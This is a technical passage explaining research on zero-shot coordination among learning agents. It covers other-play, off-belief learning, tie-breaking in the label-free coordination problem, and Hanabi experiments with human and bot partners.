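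A high cross-play score can also hide colour codes. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents each by ordinary means, pairing the agents within a population at random. Agents from different populations scored about 20 together, compared with about 23.5 within a population. On inspection, the two populations used colour hints in quite different ways, and both broke the symmetry between colours. They got along because they seldom gave colour hints at all. (These populations also differed less in their settings than the twelve models did, so the 20 is not directly comparable with the table.)

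Hu and colleagues had first tried to build on level-k reasoning, in which level 0 plays at random and each later agent learns to play well with its predecessor. After ten levels, the best cross-play score was 6.87. In hindsight they found this unsurprising, because the approach has to fail in the lever game. A level-1 agent with a random partner does best to pull one of the 1-point levers, separate runs can settle on different ones, and every higher level copies the choice below it. But Cui and colleagues later got competitive results in Hanabi with level-k reasoning by training all the levels at the same time, without needing to know the symmetries. A method that fails in the lever game can evidently still work in Hanabi, where a hint carries some information even from a partner who gives it at random.

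All of these tests use models from one research group as stand-ins for the work of independent designers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this makes other-play look better than it is. For another cooperative game, Yokai, they wrote 22 versions of the training program that differed in details such as the type of network, the learning-rate schedule and how the weights are initialised. They discarded the eleven versions whose agents played poorly even with their training partners. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 in cross-play and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a negligible difference. This suggests that such programming details matter little, at least for one game and one base algorithm. The differences they list do not include the choice of symmetries, on which real designers might also disagree.

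### Twenty people and two bots

To test whether other-play also helps with human partners, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and without any information about either. The other-play bot was the model with the best cross-play score among those trained with both other-play and the auxiliary task. The self-play bot came from earlier published work on SAD. Because some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, two people played each deck, one with each bot.

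People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot (standard error 1.23) and 9.15 with the self-play bot (standard error 1.18). They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. Teams kept their points when that happened in this experiment, so stricter scoring would have lowered both averages. The other-play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on 2 and lost on 3. If the bots were equally good, the other-play bot would win at least 15 of the 18 untied comparisons about four times in a thousand.

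This is decent evidence that people did better with one bot than with the other, but weaker evidence about why. Each method was tested with only one bot, and the two bots came from different training efforts, so other-play was not the only difference between them. The self-play bot did reasonably well by the usual measure, averaging 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Its score with people was less than half of that, which suggests that agents can share habits with each other that no person would share.

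According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), 15.75 was the best documented score with human partners at the time, compared with 15 for a hand-written program and an average of 17 for pairs of people on the website Hanab.live. The comparison is rough because the players and conditions differed.

People did not particularly enjoy playing with other-play agents. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, 2021) compared one with SmartBot, a hand-written program that tracks what each player publicly knows. Their scores with human partners did not differ statistically, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question and generally viewed the other-play agent negatively. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), which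 reports a larger experiment with 241 people, found that the two received similar ratings for teamwork, both lower than those of agents trained with off-belief learning, a later method. The other-play agent had the best average score of all the tested agents when paired with other kinds of AI. Siu and colleagues suspect that people disliked it because it relatively often played cards it should already have known were unplayable.

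### Do people ignore colours in Hanabi?

Hu and colleagues ran their experiment partly to see whether human play in Hanabi resembles other-play. The result may mean that people have no conventions tied to particular colours in Hanabi. If so, an agent that gives up such conventions loses nothing that a human partner could have used, and it stops sending signals that a human partner would misread. The result does not mean that people ignore labels in general, since participants in matching games used labels to agree on heads, roses or Tianjin.

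Known human play in the game fits the modest reading. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives two examples of conventions: hints should identify playable cards where possible, and players should discard unidentified cards from oldest to newest. Permuting the colours changes neither convention.

People rely on conventions. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compares how often played cards failed with how often they would be expected to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In games between people on Hanab.live, cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted. A player who always chose the card that looked safest on the literal evidence would have failed 15.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the cards people played.

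Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, looked at which situations produce this advantage. When people played a card straight after a colour hint had pointed to it, their failure rate was 40.9 percentage points lower than expected from the hints' literal content, as expected if they took a colour hint to mean "this card is playable". They also used a taught convention called the finesse, in which a hint about one card signals the partner to play a different one. In 193 cases, people played an unhinted card right after a colour hint to another card. Based on literal content alone, 69.6% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did. These conventions depend on the type of hint and the position of the card, and they work the same way in every colour.

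The players on Hanab.live are hardly typical of a board game club, because they belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions. Fukushima and Puphal sorted plays by features such as the type of hint, the card's position and the time since the last hint, but not by the colour named in the hint, so they could have missed a habit specific to red or blue.

People's existing conventions may also explain why the self-play bot did so badly. Fukushima and colleagues analysed older games in which people had played with three hand-written programs. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards that had a 38% to 41% chance of failing if hints were taken literally. But only 14.4% of these plays failed with one of the two programs that choose hints by reasoning about intent, compared with 34.4% with the third program, which does not. If people treat a stranger's hint as advice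 to play a card, they will soon lose their three lives with a bot whose blue hint means something else. Hu and colleagues found such codes in their own self-play agents. One agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

Other-play removes those codes but doesn't make the agent play like a person. Hu and colleagues report that an other-play agent tended to use colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, or to combine them with a later rank hint to clear up an ambiguity. Experienced human players don't usually do this, though the researchers found it easy to understand.

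Hanabi is a poor test of whether people ignore labels, because nothing about red or blue suggests "play" or "discard". A better test would pair people with an other-play agent in the game with ten equal levers, one of them red.

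## Off-belief learning: ignoring conventional meanings

Other-play cannot remove a private code that treats all colours alike, such as using any colour hint in Hanabi to mean "play your fifth card". In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that removes such codes too, by training agents to ignore any conventional meaning of a partner's past actions. The designer does not need to list the task's symmetries, and the method works the same way in a task that has none.

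Suppose Anna tells Ben that one of his cards is green. The card's colour is grounded information, since the rules guarantee that the hint is true. If the two have agreed to name colours only for playable cards, Ben can also infer that the card is playable, but only because of their agreement. Conventions can build on each other. For example, if Ben doesn't play a card that Anna has marked as playable, he might be signalling that something else is more urgent. Self-play agents can develop many such layers of convention, which only their training partners understand. Off-belief learning starts with no layers and adds them one at a time.

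### Separating the past from the future

What Ben should make of the hint depends on how Anna chooses her hints. Say that, judging by the cards Ben can see, a green card has a 30% chance of being playable. If Anna would give this hint 80% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't, the hint raises the chance to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.77.$$

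Ben doesn't know those two percentages for a stranger. In self-play, he learns them from a partner who is adapting to him at the same time, which is how arbitrary codes start.

Off-belief learning settles the matter in advance. The designer picks a fixed base policy, $\pi_0$, and the agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if $\pi_0$ had chosen every action. For the future, it assumes that everyone will follow the new policy it is learning, $\pi_1$. Let $\tau^i$ be what agent $i$ has done and seen, and let $\tau$ be a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. The value of the agent's position is

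$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau).$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)$ is the probability of the complete history $\tau$ given what the agent has seen, if $\pi_0$ chose all the past actions, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the average reward still to come if everyone plays $\pi_1$ from there. The agent computes a value $Q(a \mid \tau^i)$ in the same way for each action $a$, and chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(a \mid \tau^i)/T)$. When the temperature $T$ is low, it nearly always takes the best action. It chooses equally good actions with equal probability.

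The assumption about the past is deliberately false, because the partner in training also follows $\pi_1$. It stops codes from forming because the partner will also interpret the agent's next action as if $\pi_0$ had chosen it. A secret signal therefore doesn't help the agent, but a hint whose literal content helps the partner is still worth giving.

### Why a random base policy gives grounded play

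If $\pi_0$ picks its actions uniformly at random, Anna is as likely to give the hint when the card is playable as when it isn't. The two percentages in the calculation above are then equal and cancel, so Ben's estimate stays at 30%, though he still learns that the card is green. Hu and colleagues prove that any base policy that ignores private information has this effect. With such a policy, as $T$ approaches zero, off-belief learning produces an optimal grounded policy, which does as well as possible when all the players rely only on grounded information.

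Hanabi doesn't quite satisfy the condition, because a hint has to point to at least one card. The number of legal hints therefore depends on the partner's hand, and even a player who picks among them at random reveals something beyond a hint's literal content. The effect is small. When Fukushima and colleagues simulated such a player, its partner's plays failed 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points less often than expected from the hints' literal content alone.

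Two designers who share a base policy and a temperature should also end up with the same $\pi_1$. On the last turn of the game, the base policy fixes the agent's beliefs and the rules fix the rewards, so the formula gives exactly one set of action probabilities. The probabilities on the turn before depend only on beliefs and on those later probabilities, so they are fixed too, and the same argument applies to each earlier turn. Unlike in the lever game, an early random preference in one agent can't feed back into the other.

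Because of this uniqueness, the method doesn't need a list of symmetries. If $\pi_0$ is uniformly random, relabelling the task by one of its symmetries leaves $\pi_0$ unchanged, so the relabelled $\pi_1$ is also a policy that off-belief learning derives from $\pi_0$. There is only one such policy, so relabelling leaves $\pi_1$ unchanged too, which makes it equivariant.

### Building higher levels

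The policy trained on a random base policy is level 1. Using level 1 as the next base policy gives level 2, and so on. A level-2 agent interprets its partner's actions as those of a sensible player who uses no conventions. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the level-2 agent infers that the partner probably sees a reason against it.

Hu and colleagues prove that each level scores at least as well as the level below it, apart from a loss of at most $t_{max}T/e$, where $t_{max}$ is the maximum number of turns and $e \approx 2.718$. Cross-play scores should rise at the same pace because separate runs should agree.

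Level-k reasoning also builds up from a random player, but its level-1 agent expects the partner to act randomly in the future as well as in the past. It therefore has no reason to give help that is useful only if the partner acts on it.

Hanabi has too many possible histories to compute exact beliefs, so the researchers let the base policy play a large number of games and train a neural network to predict a player's own hand from what that player has seen. When the new policy acts during training, the program draws a made-up hand from this network, repeats the action in a copy of the game with that hand, and lets the partner respond. The program then scores the action using the rewards and values in the copy. Suppose a colour hint has come to mean "your fifth card is playable". The fifth card may be playable in the real game, but the made-up hands contain whatever the literal hints allow,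 so playing it often fails there and training does not reinforce the convention. An ordinary agent given the grounded beliefs as an extra input could still learn conventions from the rewards of real games.

### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues test the method on a small game in which Alice sees an animal, a cat or a dog with equal probability, and Bob does not. Alice can signal with a light, which doesn't change the team's reward; remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, which lowers the reward by 5; or stop the game for a reward of 1. If she doesn't stop, Bob can either stop for a reward of 0.5 or guess the animal, which adds 10 to the reward if he is right and subtracts 10 if he is wrong.

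Self-play pairs learn a code for the light and earn 10. Whether "on" means cat or dog varies from run to run, so an Alice and a Bob from different runs earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 the other half. They average about zero, less than they would earn if Alice stopped at once.

In off-belief learning with a random base policy, Bob interprets Alice's actions as if she had chosen them at random. A random Alice would set the light the same way for either animal, so Bob learns nothing from it. Guessing would earn him $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 0$ on average, so he stops for 0.5 instead. If he can see the animal, he guesses correctly and gains 10. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from stopping and $10 - 5 = 5$ from removing the barrier, so she removes it. In ten separate runs, the level-1 agents learned this policy and earned 5 both with their own partners and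 with partners from other runs.

A level-1 agent in level-k reasoning does worse. A level-1 Alice expects Bob to choose at random among his three options even when he can see the animal, so she values his choice at $(10 - 10 + 0.5)/3 \approx 0.17$. She therefore expects to lose almost 5 points by removing the barrier, and stops for 1 instead. In the experiment, higher levels of this method went straight to arbitrary light codes and never learned to remove the barrier, though this may depend on the implementation. In theory, a level-1 Bob guesses correctly whenever he sees the animal, and if a level-2 Alice knew this, she would remove the barrier.

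Repeating the off-belief step should never give the light a meaning. A level-1 Alice has no more reason to choose "on" for a dog than for a cat, so a level-2 Bob learns nothing from the light either, and the same is true at every later level. In practice, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that rarely occur in training, where errors grow from one level to the next.

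### What is lost when the light has a shared meaning

Suppose that Bob always guesses, and that he reads the light as Alice intends with probability $c$. Signalling is then worth

$$10c - 10(1-c) = 20c - 10,$$

which exceeds the 5 points from removing the barrier only when $c$ is above 0.75. Without a shared meaning, $c$ is 0.5, and the grounded choice saves the team 5 points. If Bob reads the light correctly 90% of the time, signalling is worth 8 and the grounded choice costs 3. If he always reads it correctly, removing the barrier gives up half of the available 10 points.

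Bob needs less confidence to guess than Alice needs to signal. Guessing is better than stopping for 0.5 points once he is more than 52.5% sure of the animal. If $c$ is 0.6, he should therefore guess when he sees the light, even though Alice would have done better to remove the barrier. Alice's threshold also depends on the penalty for grounded communication. If the penalty for removing the barrier were only 1 point, signalling would be better only with $c$ above 0.95, while a penalty of 8 points would lower that threshold to 0.6.

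Experiments on focal points indicate how strong a shared association has to be. Suppose a fraction $p$ of people take "on" to mean dog and the rest take it to mean cat. Two strangers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which passes 0.75 only if $p$ is above about 0.85. If the association were as strong as the 87% preference for heads that Mehta, Starmer and Sugden found, signalling would be worth about 5.5, slightly more than removing the barrier. Signalling would be worth only 2.7 if the association were as strong as the 76% preference for X over Y in the experiment by Crawford and co-workers.

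An off-belief agent removes the barrier in all of these cases. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) use the game to test language models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, and they also treat removing it as the best choice when the players share no convention.

### Scores in Hanabi

In their 2021 Hanabi experiments, Hu and colleagues trained each method five times and tested the agents with each other and with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot is an other-play agent that uses rank hints to tell its partner to play a card. Color Bot does this with colour hints, because its designers gave it extra reward for them early in training. Clone Bot imitates people's games on an online board game platform. The table gives average scores out of 25 for the two-player game.

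| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Level-k reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
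| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 points without conventions, about 3 fewer than level 4. More than 60% of the cards it played had a known colour and rank. For about another 28%, only the rank was known, but inspection showed that those cards were safe to play whatever their colour. Its cross-play score is almost the same as its self-play score, as expected from the uniqueness proof.

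Other-play's score of 22.81 with Rank Bot is unimpressive because Rank Bot comes from one of the same five other-play runs. With Color Bot, other-play scores only 4.05. Off-belief agents cope with both bots, though not equally well. From level 2 to level 4, their score with Color Bot rises by 3 points, while their score with Rank Bot falls by 1.5. At the higher levels, the agents seem to settle on colour hints to mean "play this". Every run reaches this convention, so off-belief agents can rely on it with each other, but a partner with a different convention will misunderstand it.

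Paired with Clone Bot, level 4 scored about twice as much as other-play. The gap was smaller in the three-player game, where the best off-belief level averaged 14.09 and other-play averaged 12.18.

Dizdarević and colleagues ran a larger test with human-like partners in 2025. These partners were first trained to imitate 101,096 two-player games from Hanab.live and then improved through self-play, with a penalty for straying from the imitation. Over 1,000 games with these partners, the level 4 off-belief agent averaged 21.04 and other-play averaged 13.91. The best method that learned from the 1,858 two-player games open to entrants averaged 19.41, less than the off-belief agent, which used no human data. An agent trained with the entire collection reached 22.59.

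The partners' extra training probably explains part of the rise from 16.76 with Clone Bot to 21.04. Before that training, the two imitations in Dizdarević and colleagues' study scored zero in 11% and 18% of their games with copies of themselves, and afterwards they almost never did. Clone Bot, a pure imitation, may have had the same weakness. None of these partners were live people, although participants in the 2025 experiment by Siu and co-workers rated off-belief agents above other-play agents for teamwork. It is also unclear how well off-belief agents from different programming teams would work together, since Wolski and colleagues tested robustness to programming details only for other-play.

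### Failure in the lever game

*Off-Belief Learning* guarantees a unique policy only if the players take turns. For simultaneous moves, Hu and colleagues suggest ordering the moves and hiding the first player's move until the second has chosen. *Expected Return Symmetries* claims that the method fails in a lever game even with this change, because agents that assume random play end up playing randomly.

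The game has three equal levers and two rounds. A match pays 1 point, and after the first round each player sees what the other pulled. Other-play agents pull a random lever at first. If they match, they repeat it, and if they don't, both switch to the one lever that neither has pulled. They match in the first round one time in three and always match in the second, so they earn 4/3 on average. (This assumes that a mismatch pays nothing, as in the paper's reward formula. Its text puts the penalty at −1, which would not give 4/3.)

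We can check the claim by working backwards. In the second round, the player who moves last has to match a hidden pull that has already happened. An off-belief agent assumes the base policy made that pull at random, so each lever has a one-in-three chance of matching and the agent chooses at random too. The player who moves first expects this and has no reason to prefer any lever either. The same reasoning applies to the first round, so the pair earns 2/3, half of what other-play earns. Level 1 is therefore also a uniformly random policy, so using it as the base for level 2 changes nothing, and the claim holds at every level.

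The unused lever stands out because of the structure of the game, even without labels. But to use it, a player must expect the partner to reason the same way about a move that neither can see. The off-belief assumption rules out that expectation along with arbitrary codes.

The original ten-lever game produces a similar failure. Against a random pull, any 1-point lever is worth slightly more than the odd lever. At a low temperature, both players therefore spread their choices over the nine 1-point levers and earn 1/9 on average. That is no better than two strangers from self-play, whereas other-play earns 0.9. If the base policy instead pulled the odd lever 11% of the time and split the remaining pulls equally among the others, the odd lever would become the best reply and both players would choose it. But the designers would have to agree on that base policy in advance, and it may not suit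 other games. Hanabi players take turns in the open and never have to match a hidden move, so this weakness does not show up in the scores above.

### Measuring conventions

Cross-play scores reveal that agents have incompatible conventions, but not what the conventions are. A more direct measure is the convention gap, the difference between expected and actual failures that Fukushima and colleagues calculated for human games. For play $i$, let $\hat{p}_i$ be the probability of failure on the literal evidence alone, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the card does fail and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ plays, the gap is

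$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i.$$

In the worked example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card is playable if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. Eight cards that fit the hints are unaccounted for. One is a red 2, two are blue 4s, and the other five would fail. The literal probability of failure is therefore 5/8. If players in such positions fail less often than that, the gap is positive.

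Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions: the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal content they reveal. If the first two conditions hold, a lasting gap means that the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content. In a simulation of 2.06 million plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points.

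A positive gap does not prove that the players share a convention. If Anna prefers to hint at playable cards and Ben has a fixed habit of playing whatever she hints at, his plays will fail less often than predicted. One such pair of simple programs had a gap of 15.5 points. A gap near zero can also mislead. An agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe has a gap of zero whatever its partner conveys. Gaps in different situations can also cancel out. A level-1 agent paired with a level-5 agent had an overall gap of 0.1 points, even though its plays of unhinted cards failed 19.5 points more often than predicted.

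The table compares off-belief agents in self-play with pairs of people on Hanab.live. The developers of off-belief learning released the level 5 model but did not report on it in their paper.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
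| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

At each higher level, the agents play cards that look riskier on the literal evidence, but from level 2 on only 2% to 3% of their plays fail. Fukushima and Puphal traced most of the rise to agents playing a card as soon as their partner has named its colour. Such plays make up 18% of the total at level 1, with a gap of 1 point. At level 5 they make up 40%, with a gap of 40 points, and account for three-quarters of the overall gap. This fits the way the levels are built. If grounded players tend to point out useful cards, agents at the next level can treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable, and agents at the level after that can count on their partners to read it that way.

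To find out how much the agents depend on this habit, Fukushima and Puphal barred level-5 agents from playing a card straight after a colour hint. The average score dropped from 24.10 to 22.07, and the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When they were barred from ever playing a card on a colour hint alone, the score fell by 5.77 points. Fukushima and Puphal also blocked the eight kinds of play that contributed most to the gap. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the total drop from blocking them one at a time, apparently because the agents can convey a message another way as long as one is available. The agents were not retrained, and might have learned to recover some of the lost points if they had been.

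### Where people fall

People have a larger gap than any off-belief level, but their games averaged 18.52 points, compared with 24.16 for level 5 in self-play.

People don't behave like a level 6 agent, either. Fukushima and Puphal sorted plays into 21 situations and measured how far each level's gap was from the human gap in each. In the situations they consider common to people and agents, the average distance fell from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2, and people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. This comparison excludes the 11 situations in which people exceeded every level, so it was bound to make people and agents look more alike. When those are included, the distance keeps falling slightly at the higher levels.

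For plays that immediately follow a colour hint, the gap is almost the same for people (40.9 points) and level-5 agents (40.3 points). They differ most when a hint about one card prompts the partner to play another, as in the finesse. People made 2.6% of their plays right after a colour hint to a different card, with a gap of 61 points, compared with 0.3% and 14 points for level-5 agents. The pattern also appeared in a second collection of 1,858 human games from the same website.

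Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce a finesse, because each level interprets a hint only as the level below would have meant it. If no lower level ever hints at one card to get another played, the next level has no reason to respond that way, and a player who gave such a hint would gain nothing. The people on Hanab.live didn't have to discover the finesse in small steps, since their community teaches it. They also relied on conventions earlier in the game, with a gap of 18 points in the first five turns compared with 7 for level 5. Hu and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method can't form new conventions with a partner during a game, as humans can.

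## The label-free coordination problem and its ties

Hu and colleagues' case for other-play assumes that the designers share no labels and that no two incompatible policies tie for the best score. Treutlein and colleagues defined the first assumption precisely and worked out what designers could do about ties. A rule for choosing among the tied policies solves the problem as they defined it, but they took this as a reason to change the definition.

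### Two descriptions of one task

A symmetry maps a task to itself. To describe two designers who write down the same task with different labels, Treutlein and colleagues use an isomorphism, which maps one Dec-POMDP to another. An isomorphism $f$ from task $D$ to task $E$ pairs each agent, state, action and observation in $D$ with exactly one in $E$. The two tasks must have the same horizon, and their probabilities and rewards must agree once $f$ has translated the labels. For the rewards, the condition is

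$$R^D(s, a) = R^E(f(s), f(a)).$$

A symmetry is then an isomorphism from a task to itself. This definition is broader than Hu and colleagues' because it also includes symmetries that swap the agents or relabel one agent's actions differently from another's.

In the two-stage lever game, two agents each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. In each round, they earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Before the second round, each sees what the other pulled in the first. Suppose another designer describes this game but numbers the second agent's levers the other way round. The game is still the same, but its rewards are now described as 1 when the agents' numbers differ and -1 when they match.

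An isomorphism also translates policies. If $\pi$ is a policy for $D$, then $f^*\pi$ is the corresponding policy for $E$:

$$(f^*\pi)_j(a \mid \tau) = \pi_{f^{-1}(j)}\big(f^{-1}(a) \mid f^{-1}(\tau)\big).$$

To find how likely agent $j$ is to take action $a$ after history $\tau$, one translates all three back into the labels of $D$ and looks up the probability in the original policy. Treutlein and colleagues prove that the translated policy earns the same average reward in $E$ as the original in $D$.

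The two-stage game can be numbered in 32 ways, because there are two ways to number the agents, two ways to number each agent's levers and two ways to number each agent's observations. Four of these are symmetries, which leave the description unchanged. They consist of swapping the two levers for everyone, swapping the two agents, doing both, or doing neither. The 32 numberings therefore produce only 8 different descriptions. Each description can be translated back into the original in four equally valid ways, and it contains no basis for choosing between them.

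### The game between the designers

Treutlein and colleagues define the label-free coordination game for a task $D$ as a game whose players are the designers, one for each agent. It has four steps:

1. Each designer receives a description of $D$, drawn at random and separately from the others'. All descriptions use the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on as labels, so the designers share a format but don't know what the others' numbers refer to.
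2. Each designer runs a learning algorithm, which takes the description and returns policies for the whole team.
3. A randomly chosen isomorphism translates each team's policies back into the original task.
4. The first designer supplies the first agent, the second designer supplies the second agent, and so on, and these agents play together.

For two designers who use the algorithms $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the payoff is

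$$U^D(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \mathbb{E}_{D_1, D_2}\, \mathbb{E}_{f_1, f_2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(1)}, \pi^{(2)}}\Big[J^D\big(\pi^{(1)}_1, \pi^{(2)}_2\big)\Big].$$

The term in brackets is the average reward, in the original task, of a team whose first agent comes from designer 1 and whose second comes from designer 2. Here $\pi^{(i)}$ is a policy that $\sigma_i$ learned on the description $D_i$, after translation by $f_i$. The innermost average is over training runs, since an algorithm may learn different policies in different runs. The other two averages are over the possible translations and descriptions. Every designer receives the same payoff.

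The label-free coordination problem is to find one algorithm $\sigma$ that maximizes $U^D(\sigma, \sigma)$ when everybody uses it. The problem can also cover a set of tasks, but an algorithm is optimal for the set exactly when it is optimal for each task in it, so it is enough to study one task at a time.

In the ten-lever game, an agreement such as "pull the lowest-numbered 1-point lever" doesn't work, because the numbering is random and that lever could be any of the nine. An agreement to pull the 0.9-point lever still works.

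Researchers rarely relabel a task before each training run, and usually they don't need to. With some algorithms, relabelling the task relabels the distribution of policies they might learn in the same way, so an ordinary cross-play test on a single description gives the same value as the formula. Treutlein and colleagues expect this to be true of standard neural networks that start from random weights and represent each option by its own input, although they do not prove it. Self-play can also have this property, as long as each run is equally likely to settle on any of the levers.

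### Two ways to use a match

In the first round of the two-stage game, nothing distinguishes the levers, so agents without labels pull at random and match half the time. After a match, both know which lever they pulled and which they didn't. They are then sure to match again if both repeat their choice or both switch.

Other-play allows both options. An agent's relabelling stays the same for both rounds, so "the lever I just pulled" refers to the same lever whatever the agent calls it.

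After a mismatch, the agents would match if one stayed and the other moved. But the game treats the agents alike, so a label-free rule cannot assign these roles. (Hu and colleagues' original definition would allow it, because it does not include swaps of the agents.) Both agents must therefore repeat with the same probability $p$, and their average reward in the second round is

$$2p(1-p) - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = -(1-2p)^2.$$

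This value is never above 0, and it equals 0 when each agent flips a coin. The paper's proof mistakenly gives the value as 0 for every $p$, but this does not affect the conclusion.

A pair that follows the same rule after a match earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is the highest possible other-play score. If one agent repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and they earn

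$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

More generally, suppose that one designer's algorithm learns "repeat" with probability $\alpha$ and the other's with probability $\beta$. They earn on average

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2\alpha - 1)(2\beta - 1).$$

If both algorithms learn each rule half the time, they earn 0. Even if both learn "repeat" 90% of the time, they earn only 0.32. Treutlein and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns each rule in some runs can reach the best other-play score in every run without being optimal for the label-free coordination problem.

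This contradicts part of Hu and colleagues' claim about the game between designers. When both algorithms learn each rule half the time, neither designer gains by changing only their own algorithm, because every choice is worth 0 with a partner who is equally likely to repeat or switch. Other-play is therefore still an equilibrium. But two designers whose algorithms always learn "repeat" are also in equilibrium and earn 0.5, so other-play with unresolved ties is not the best equilibrium.

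Relabelling cannot remove this tie, because it turns "pull lever 1" into "pull lever 2" but leaves "repeat" unchanged. It also left unchanged the Hanabi code in which any colour hint means "play your fifth card". The tie depends on there being exactly two levers. With ten levers, agents that have just matched would have nine others to switch to and no way to agree on one, so only "repeat" is optimal.

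### When agents have to randomise

Treating the agents alike can also make randomness necessary. In another of Treutlein and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose once between two actions. They earn 1 if their choices differ, lose 0.5 if both choose the first action, and lose 1 if both choose the second.

With assigned roles they could earn 1 every time. Without roles, both agents must choose the first action with the same probability $p$, which earns

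$$-\tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + 2p(1-p) - (1-p)^2.$$

The best choice is $p = 4/7$, which earns 1/7. Two agents that always chose the same action would lose points, and two that took different actions but swapped roles at random would earn only 1/8. Two people face a similar difficulty when they have to claim different discs but can tell themselves apart only as "me" and "the other".

The need for randomness also complicates training. Hu and colleagues could run any self-play algorithm on scrambled copies of a task because maximising their objective is the same as ordinary self-play in a modified task. Every Dec-POMDP has an optimal policy that never randomises, so this shortcut cannot work in general once relabellings can swap the agents. Treutlein and colleagues instead used a policy gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly.

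### Other-play with tie-breaking

If the designers also agree on how to rank the tied policies, they can all choose the same one. The ranking must always have a single winner, and the winners in any two descriptions of the same task must be corresponding policies. One such ranking for the two-stage game puts the policy with more strongly correlated actions first, so the designers choose "repeat".

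For a method that works in any task, Treutlein and colleagues use a neural network with random weights that nobody ever trains. Each designer trains $K$ policies with other-play and has each of them play many games under random relabellings. A program then removes the labels from the record of each game by replacing the first lever an agent pulls with 0 and the next new lever with 1. After a match, an agent that repeats has the record 0, 0, and one that switches has the record 0, 1, whichever lever it pulled first. The network turns each record into a number, and the designer keeps the policy with the highest average. With $H$ for the record of a game, $\iota$ for the step that removes the labels and $h$ for the random network, the score of a policy is

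$$\chi(\pi) = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\rho} \mathbb{E}\big[h(\rho(\iota(H)))\big].$$

The sum runs over all $N!$ orders $\rho$ in which the record can list the $N$ agents, so the score does not depend on which agent comes first.

The numbers have no meaning of their own. They are useful because designers who share the network's random seed get the same weights, compute the same ranking and choose the same kind of policy.

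Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free coordination problem, and that its payoff equals the best other-play score. No common algorithm can earn more because, as Hu and colleagues explained, without labels each designer's agent behaves like a random mixture of relabelled policies, and no such mixture beats the best other-play score. Tie-breaking reaches this limit because it prevents the designers from choosing incompatible maximisers.

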